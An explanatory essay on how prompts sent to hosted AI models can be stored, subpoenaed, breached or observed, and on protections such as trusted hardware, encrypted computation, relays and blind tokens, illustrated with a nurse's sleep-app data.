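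As The Stack noted, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The change is in who holds it.

*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The rollout doesn't seem to have reached everyone, since a day later Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days' retention as the default and described the new system as arriving in phases. In the meantime, Anthropic offers some customers temporary zero data retention on the Fable models, but only for "their own internal business applications", which excludes a sleep app for the public. Some products built on Claude may pass the offer on, but only to their own business customers, so the nurse doesn't qualify.

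| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who holds the keys | What reaches the provider's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its most capable models | Anthropic, or the cloud company for some platforms | Anthropic or the cloud company, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer | The customer | No content for routine review; flags go to the customer |
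| Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | The customer | The customer | Category and severity of an alert |
| Private Safety Processing with OpenAI's storage, as previewed | OpenAI | The customer | Category and severity of an alert |

A bank that uses a model to check its own contracts clearly gains from holding the log, because it would have those documents anyway. The gain is less obvious for the nurse. The provider's log would hold her digests under a user number, while the developer's log would hold them next to the list that links that number to her email address. If a small app company secured its cloud account poorly, a thief could learn far more from that copy than from one at OpenAI or Anthropic.

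The developer may not need the most powerful model to give advice about sleep after night shifts, and Anthropic's rule applies only to the models on its list. A smaller model with zero data retention would leave no 30-day log with either company, as long as the app didn't create one.

### How Google and DeepSeek compare

Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API depended on whether the developer paid. Google promised not to use paying developers' prompts and responses to improve its products, but it kept them for 55 days to detect abuse. At any time, it could therefore have seven or eight of the nurse's digests. With the free version, Google could use the content to improve its products and human reviewers could read it, though Google first separated it from the developer's account. Google told developers not to submit personal information through the free version. It treated free use in the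 European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom like paid use.

This matters for small apps, because a developer might build a prototype on the free version and give it to a few real users. Separating the data from the account would protect the developer's identity but leave the five squares in the prompt unchanged.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, promised much less in its 2025 privacy policy. It stored data on servers in China and kept it for as long as it needed, with no fixed limit. It could use what people typed to train and otherwise improve its technology. The policy covered DeepSeek's app and website, so it would be fairer to compare it with ChatGPT's consumer terms than with OpenAI's API terms.

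### The court order to keep deleted chats

A court can order a provider to act against its contract with a developer. The clearest example comes from the copyright lawsuits that *The New York Times*, other news organisations and authors brought against OpenAI. The news organisations wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and they worried that OpenAI was destroying evidence whenever it deleted a conversation.

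On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

OpenAI told customers that the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and API traffic, except from developers with zero data retention. If the nurse's app had been running that summer on the default terms, her digests would have stayed on OpenAI's servers after the promised 30 days. With zero data retention, OpenAI would have had no digests to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep data it had already set aside.

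### Twenty million conversations

The next dispute was about handing conversations over. The news organisations had asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. These were consumer chats, so they would not have included requests from an app like the nurse's.

OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She refused to reconsider in December, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026.

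The judges accepted that users had a real interest in privacy but held that three safeguards reduced it enough: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order restricted who could see it and for what purpose. They also considered conversations without copied articles relevant, because those could bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about secretly recorded telephone calls, but Stein distinguished it because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

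The size of the sample does little to protect anyone in it. De-identification protects them better, but it has the same limits as any removal of identifiers. The protective order is probably the strongest safeguard, because a lawyer who may use the conversations only for the case, and who risks punishment for misuse, is much less dangerous than a stranger with a copy. That protection lasts only as long as the files stay with people authorized to have them.

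The dispute over evidence continued with a motion for sanctions in July 2026, and the lawsuits were still pending in November. For developers, it is already fairly clear that a court can override a promise to delete data in 30 days at any time before the deletion, but it can't order a provider to produce data it never stored.

### A breach at a supplier

Attackers can get a provider's customer data by breaking into another company that holds it. In November 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to track how people used its API website, and copied a file on OpenAI's API customers. According to OpenAI, the file could include the name and email address on an account, a rough location, the browser and operating system, and user or organisation IDs. It contained no prompts, responses, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after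 the breach.

Zero data retention wouldn't have prevented the breach, because it covers only content and the breach exposed system data. The nurse would have been safe because the account belongs to the developer, but someone who sends their own location history with their own API key would not have been. Mixpanel held names and email addresses, which could be matched with that person's prompts if a second leak exposed prompts and account numbers.

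### When the police ask

Police can ask a provider about a person they already suspect, or they can start from the data and ask who produced it. *Forbes* reported an example of the second in October 2025. An undercover American agent was chatting with the unknown administrator of a child abuse website, who mentioned some prompts he had given ChatGPT. Investigators then obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to hand over information about whoever had written them. The case concerned consumer chats, but the method is not limited to them.

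Location records have a longer history of such searches. *Chatrie v. United States* arose from the robbery of a credit union in Virginia in 2019. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which is used to find out whose phones were at a given place and time. Google first gave them 19 accounts, without names, that its records placed within 150 metres of the building during a one-hour period. The police picked nine and received two hours of movements for each, including those outside that radius. They then picked three, and Google named the account holders, including Okello Chatrie, who was convicted.

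Chatrie argued that the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. A federal appeals court ruled against him in April 2025, though its judges were deeply divided over the reasons. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear his appeal.

The three steps would work with digests too. Police could use a warrant to request from a model provider every user number recorded in the hospital's square on a certain night. The square has about eleven times the area of the circle in *Chatrie*, so the first list would include many more innocent people, very likely including the nurse. The provider couldn't name her, but the developer could if the police brought her user number and a second warrant.

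Google has since moved the location history at issue in *Chatrie* from its own servers to people's phones, which leaves it largely unable to answer such warrants, whether or not the Fourth Amendment forbids them.

### When the company is sold

A company's promises about user data may also not survive its bankruptcy. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block a sale of users' chats. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said that user data would move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

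These are consumer chats, often very intimate ones, and they aren't covered by a developer's contract. The nurse faces a similar risk from the developer of her health app. OpenAI and Google are unlikely to be broken up and sold soon, but small health apps often fail. If the app's developer went bankrupt, its list of accounts and stored digests could be its most valuable remaining assets.

If a company's privacy policy forbids it to transfer personal information, American bankruptcy law requires a court to approve the sale of that information, normally after an independent ombudsman has looked at the effect on consumers. But the law defines personal information mainly as names, postal and email addresses, telephone numbers and similar details, and facts connected to an identified person. A buyer could argue that a file of digests with only user numbers falls outside that definition, so removing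 the identifiers might make the nurse's record easier to sell.

### What can a developer check?

A developer can see evidence for some of these promises. It can confirm in OpenAI's settings that zero data retention is on for a project, and check in its own code that the app doesn't use conversations, stored files or batches. It can read the contract and keep dated copies in case the wording changes, as Anthropic's did. If the developer holds the monitoring log, it can see what the log contains and delete it on time. If it holds the encryption key, it can make the stored copies unreadable by withdrawing the key.

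The digest was readable on the provider's machines while the model was answering. None of this lets the developer check from outside whether it was copied elsewhere, or whether any copy was deleted. Anthropic offers eligible customers a record of when its staff open their data, which could expose a careless employee. The record would be less useful against a dishonest company, because the company produces it.

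The promise about training is especially hard to test. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that they don't train on business customers' data without permission. Forlini reports that many data security experts think the companies could still learn from how customers use their models, without training on the data directly. Her article gives no evidence that either company does this, but a developer couldn't rule it out from its own account. Outside auditors can check a provider's procedures, but they see only samples, and the developer has to trust the auditor. Tetali argues that encryption and protected hardware can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone.

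The nurse is the least able to check what happens to her data. In Europe, she can ask the developer what data it holds about her, who received it and how long the developer intends to keep it. The reply might name OpenAI and mention zero data retention, but she couldn't see whether that setting was on, or whether ten weeks of her data were still stored in a conversation the developer had forgotten to delete.

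## Can a remote model compute on data its operator cannot read?

Even with zero data retention, the provider's machines read the digest while the model answers, and the developer has to trust what the provider says happens to it. Engineers have tried to reduce the need for that trust by running models on hardware the operator can't see into, by computing on text that stays encrypted, and by hiding who sent the request. Each method protects the nurse from different people and depends on an assumption that could fail.

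### Hardware that shuts out its operator

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area of a processor meant to keep the machine's operator from reading the data inside it. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory, so an administrator who copied that memory would get only scrambled data. Inside the protected area, the model processes the user's text unencrypted, so the method can work with large models at close to normal speed.

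Providers also have a commercial reason to use this hardware, since a thief who copied a model's files could run it without paying. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, covers protecting both the model and the customer's data.

The nurse's phone needs to know what is running in the protected area before it sends anything there. It finds out through attestation, which works roughly like this:

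1. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each program before running it. Changing a single character of a program changes its fingerprint.
2. The protected program creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and passes the public key to the hardware.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint and the public key. It signs with a secret built into the chip, which the chip's maker vouches for.
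4. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of the programs it accepts.
5. If both are right, the phone encrypts the digest with the public key. Only the program that passed the check can decrypt it.

In some systems, a separate key service carries out the fourth step and releases a decryption key only to software that passes. Either way, the developer's server can forward the digest but cannot read it.

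According to the chip maker NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual requests. The added delay comes mostly from encrypting each piece of work before it goes to the AI chip, and from moving data between that chip and the main processor.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A program that sent a copy of every digest to an advertiser would produce an equally valid report. So someone has to examine the code, and the phone has to send data only to the version they examined.

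### How Apple and Google do it

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system the company introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the fingerprint of every software release in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry undetected. An iPhone encrypts its request only to servers whose software fingerprints match the log. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and they lose the keys to their stored data at every restart.

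Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update becomes available. A harmful version could therefore run for weeks before outsiders could inspect it, but its fingerprint would stay in the log as evidence. *PCC* (2024), a review by the security company Trail of Bits, called the design far better than many others. It also pointed out that Apple can promise to retain nothing only if it uses the system solely to answer requests, because training a model on the data would preserve some of it.

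Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar system for features on phones such as the Pixel. The request enters through a server with an AMD trusted execution environment, then goes to Google's own AI chips, which have comparable protection. Before the reply leaves, another protected server checks it against Google's policies.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine the system, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on it. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), their report, explains how the phone verifies that it has reached the right server. The phone's software contains a public key, and Google's internal key service will use the matching private key only on behalf of servers that have passed attestation, a check of the software they run. Google's own systems carry out this check, so the phone has to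 rely on Google, whereas an iPhone itself compares the software's fingerprint with a public log.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system gives strong protection against a rogue administrator, but that Google could still extract users' data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization". They consider this unavoidable because a company that designs a chip can always include a way to extract data. Apple also designs its own chips, so the same argument applies to it.

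At launch, Google published only the fingerprints of its server software and said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, still called Google's assurances difficult to verify.

In 2026, Apple began running some of its requests in Google's data centres, on Intel and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple still controls the software and keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every machine. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software, so an attacker who stole one vendor's signing key would still need another's.

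### Which models can a developer use this way?

OpenAI has started testing its frontier models on such hardware with a small group of businesses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the test of the service, called Private Inference, on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that other companies can register their interest but that OpenAI has given no date for a general release. OpenAI hasn't published a price either, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). The nurse's developer probably couldn't use the service yet.

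Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced protected hardware for its Model Vault in September. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Model Vault gives each customer a separate installation, which neither Cohere nor the cloud company is supposed to be able to read. Cohere plans to publish the software that runs it so auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak prompts.

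Smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice also sell access to models on protected hardware. Developers can use these services now, but their recent record shows that a lot can go wrong.

### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, showing that somebody who can open a server may be able to defeat its protection. Each attack placed a small device between the processor and its memory. The device for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the equipment for each of the other two cost less than $1,000.

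WireTap and TEE.fail exploited the way the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so someone who watches the memory traffic for long enough can work out secrets from the repetitions. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, worked on recent Intel and AMD servers and recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, and the nurse's phone would send her digest to that machine. The researchers showed that the attack also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's AI chips, which depends on the main processor.

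TEE.fail requires both physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The company that runs the data centre has both, while a hacker abroad or someone on a café's wi-fi has neither. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is a serious gap for customers who bought the protection because they don't trust the data centre, though it is a reasonable limit for those who only need protection from hackers.

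Some attacks don't require physical access. In January 2026, researchers at the German institute CISPA published StackWarp, an attack that let someone who controlled the host machine interfere with programs in AMD's protected area. AMD fixed the flaw with an update, but an update helps only if operators install it and phones reject servers without it. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, machines were still passing attestation in 2022 months after researchers had disclosed flaws in them.

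To guard against physical attackers, Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors a further inspection at the data centre. Apple also tries to prevent anyone who compromises a server from choosing a victim. Each phone encrypts its request to only a few servers, and the system that picks them isn't given the user's identity. If each request were encrypted to 10 of 1,000 servers, one compromised server could decrypt about 1% of requests, but the attacker couldn't direct a particular person's requests to it.

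The digest weakens this defence. An attacker who can read 1% of requests could search them for night shifts at her hospital. If she sent one digest a week for a year, the attacker would have a 41% chance of being able to read at least one of them.

### Mistakes in the software

Intruders reached two providers of this kind in 2026 without breaking the hardware. Miller (2026) describes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* a test in which the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only on protected hardware. The server involved had been left in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Attackers had also got in through a monitoring system outside the protected area.

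In early November, an attacker ran malicious code inside NEAR AI's protected area. The hardware had worked as designed, but the software it protected had a flaw. Volunteers who reviewed the published code had warned in August that some of the software's controls lacked a password, but they missed the remaining steps that made an attack possible.

Miller also reports a design flaw at Venice, which passes encrypted prompts on to other providers. The key used to encrypt the answers was sent outside the encrypted part of the request, so anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed this. He found that the software behind these services had received only one professional audit, which covered a single component in 2025.

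For most developers, errors like these are a more likely danger than a device attached to a memory bus. They also show that publishing code helps only if someone competent reads it closely and the operator fixes what they find. Still, an ordinary provider's staff can read prompts without exploiting any flaw, so a well-run protected service is a clear improvement.

### Computing on encrypted text

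Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. A toy version can add two numbers. Suppose the nurse slept 5 hours on Monday and 7 on Tuesday. Her phone adds a secret number to each, 4,182 to the first and 9,310 to the second, and sends 4,187 and 9,317. The server can't read the original figures, but it adds the two it received and returns 13,504. The phone subtracts the sum of the secrets, 13,492, and gets 12 hours.

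Real schemes can also multiply encrypted numbers, which is enough for most of the arithmetic in a language model. But some steps aren't simple sums and products, such as calculating how much each word should influence the others. Ganesh and colleagues explain that the server has to approximate these steps with long chains of additions and multiplications, which are slow and can become inaccurate. In most schemes, each multiplication also adds a little error to the encrypted number, and removing that error takes a lot more computation.

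The nurse has to trust much less than she would with protected hardware. She has to trust her phone and the mathematics, but not the provider, the cloud company or the maker of the server's chips.

Secure multi-party computation divides the work between several servers. To share the figure 5, a nurse's phone could send 3,871 to one company and −3,866 to another. Each number looks random by itself, but together they add up to 5. The companies can add shared numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages for each multiplication. The method fails if the companies combine their shares, so the nurse has to trust them not to. Such companies are hard to find for a commercial model, because its owner would have to let competitors or partners help run it.

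### What it costs per word

Encrypted language models became much faster in 2026. In April, Agyemang and colleagues wrote that homomorphic encryption was 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computing for models with more than 100 million parameters. On 30 November, the company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs the eight-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted text. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens per second, using eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Belfort describes this as more than 20 times faster than the best academic systems.

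*OpenPcc* reports that THOR, an academic system, reached about 0.2 tokens per second. But THOR was designed for BERT, a model about 70 times smaller that processes text rather than generating it, so the gap between the two systems is much larger than these speeds suggest.

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used multi-party computation to run a model with seven billion parameters on three servers. With a prompt of only eight tokens, it took several minutes to produce one token, and the servers exchanged nearly two gigabytes of data. More recent methods are faster. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that multi-party computation now takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary computing.

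| Method | Model and machines | Speed | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting | Llama 3.1 8B on one data-centre chip | Typically over 100 tokens a second | A few bytes of text, plus packaging |
| Homomorphic encryption (Bel-0, 2026) | Llama 3.1 8B on eight chips | About 2 tokens a second | Not stated in the announcement |
| Multi-party computation (*PUMA*, 2023) | LLaMA 7B on three servers | Several minutes a token | Nearly 2 gigabytes |

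Bel-0 is 50 times slower than ordinary hosting at 100 tokens per second and uses eight times as many chips, so it needs 400 times as much chip time for one user. The difference in chip time per user is larger in practice, because an ordinary chip can serve many users at once.

A reply of 300 tokens would take about two and a half minutes, which the nurse could tolerate for advice she reads once a week. But Belfort warns that people should use Bel-0 only with test data for now. A model of this size can also run on a good laptop, where her data wouldn't have to leave her possession. Encryption will be much more useful to her once it works with models too large for her own devices. Belfort plans a model designed for encrypted computing in 2027 and aims to make the method cheaper than running models in-house by 2029.

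### Hiding who is asking

A provider that has to read the digest may still not need to know where the digest came from. The phone can encrypt the request for the provider and send it through a relay, which is a server run by another company. The relay's operator can see the phone's network address but can't read the request. The provider can read the request but sees only the relay's address. Both Apple and Google use relays run by third parties.

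This works only if the relay's operator and the provider don't compare records. A sleep app developer's own server would be a poor choice of relay, because the developer has a contract with the provider and knows every user's email address.

The provider also needs to know that someone has paid. If the phone sent an account number, the relay would do little to hide the user's identity. Blind signatures solve this by letting a company sign a token without seeing it, somewhat like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed, carbon-lined envelope.

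The usual method can be shown with small numbers. The company publishes the numbers 33 and 3, and keeps 7 secret. To sign a number, the company raises it to the 7th power and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power and taking the remainder again, which gives back the original number.

1. The phone picks 5 as its token and 2 as a secret disguise. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the company.
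2. The company charges the account and signs. 7⁷ leaves 28, so it returns 28.
3. The phone divides by its disguise and gets 14, a valid signature on 5.
4. Later, the phone spends the token by showing 5 and 14. The provider checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves 5.

The company saw 7 and 28 when it issued the token, and the provider sees 5 and 14 when the phone uses it. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long. Even if the company and the provider are the same, it can't tell from the numbers which sale produced which token. Apple's system uses single-use credentials of this kind, and Google has a separate server exchange the phone's credentials for an anonymous token.

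Timing can still link a token's purchase to its use. If only one person buys a token on a given night and somebody uses one a minute later, the provider can guess who used it. Anderson and colleagues found that timing might also reveal the identity of users behind Google's relay under particular conditions, though they rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that matching users' requests is difficult because so many people use the system at once.

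### When the digest names its sender

The relay and the token would remove the nurse's network address and account from the request but leave the digest unchanged. The payroll office could still match her home square and shifts against its own files. The provider could still recognise the same five squares every week, even if each request came with a new token and no user number.

A relay helps most when the app sends very little. If the request is "Two short sleeps after late shifts. What could help?", the phone's network address may be the most identifying thing the provider receives, and once it is hidden, a great many people could have sent the same question. A developer who can make only one change should therefore shorten the digest rather than add a relay.

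Anonymous tokens also make abuse harder to police, just as changing user numbers would. The provider can limit how many tokens each account receives, but to stop misuse it would have to examine each request as it arrives.

### What an observer can learn from encrypted traffic

None of these methods hides that the nurse's phone is exchanging data. Of the eight techniques Agyemang and colleagues compared, only answering queries on the user's own computer defends against an observer who studies timing.

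Such an observer can learn more than when she uses the app. Chatbots usually send a reply a few words at a time, as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size or timing of each piece, which vary with what the model is writing.

In *Whisper Leak*, published in November 2025, Microsoft researchers tested how much packet sizes and timing reveal about a conversation's topic. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in many wordings, mixed in thousands of unrelated questions, and trained software to identify the money laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone. For many of the models, the software scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it found with the share of its alarms that were correct.

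Because such conversations are rare in practice, the researchers also estimated the results for an observer looking for one target conversation among 10,000 others. For many models, the software could still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm. The observer would miss most people asking about the topic, but could be fairly sure about those it identified.

The researchers told the providers about the attack before publishing. OpenAI and Microsoft added random text of varying length to each piece of the reply to disguise its size, and Mistral and xAI also introduced fixes. Microsoft said its change reduced the attack to a level it no longer considered a practical risk. The researchers tested padding, grouping several tokens into one packet and adding dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

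If the nurse asks her question over the hospital's wi-fi, the observer would be her employer. The hospital could learn that she uses a sleep app and perhaps that she asked about tiredness, but not what the digest contains. Weekly advice doesn't need to appear word by word, so the developer can easily reduce this risk by having the server wait for the whole reply, pad it to a standard length and send it all at once.

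### What a court could obtain

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a subpoena can't force a provider to hand over requests it can't read. This is convincing for past requests if the system really deleted them, but less so for future ones, because a court might order the provider to change its software. Under Apple's design, iPhones wouldn't send requests to the changed software unless its fingerprint appeared in the public log, where outsiders could notice it. In 2016, an American court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so the case didn't settle how far such orders can go.

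A court could also seek the data from the nurse's phone or the developer, if either had kept a copy. The table compares only what each observer could get from the remote service.

| Route | Provider's staff | Cloud host | Network observer | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted model | The digest | The digest, if the model runs on its machines | The server contacted, times and sizes | Anything stored, and future requests if it orders the provider to keep them |
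| Trusted execution environment | Nothing, unless the software is flawed or the company changes it | Nothing, unless it attacks the hardware | The same | Nothing already deleted; perhaps future requests, if it can order a change to the software |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted text | Encrypted text | The same | Encrypted text, unless it also gets the key from her phone |
| Multi-party computation | One share, meaningless alone | One share, if it hosts only one server | The servers contacted, times and sizes | The digest, if the companies kept their shares and it can reach enough of them |
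| Relay and blind tokens, with an ordinary model | The digest, without her network address or account | The same as the provider's staff | The relay contacted, times and sizes | The digest from the provider and her address from the relay, if both kept records |
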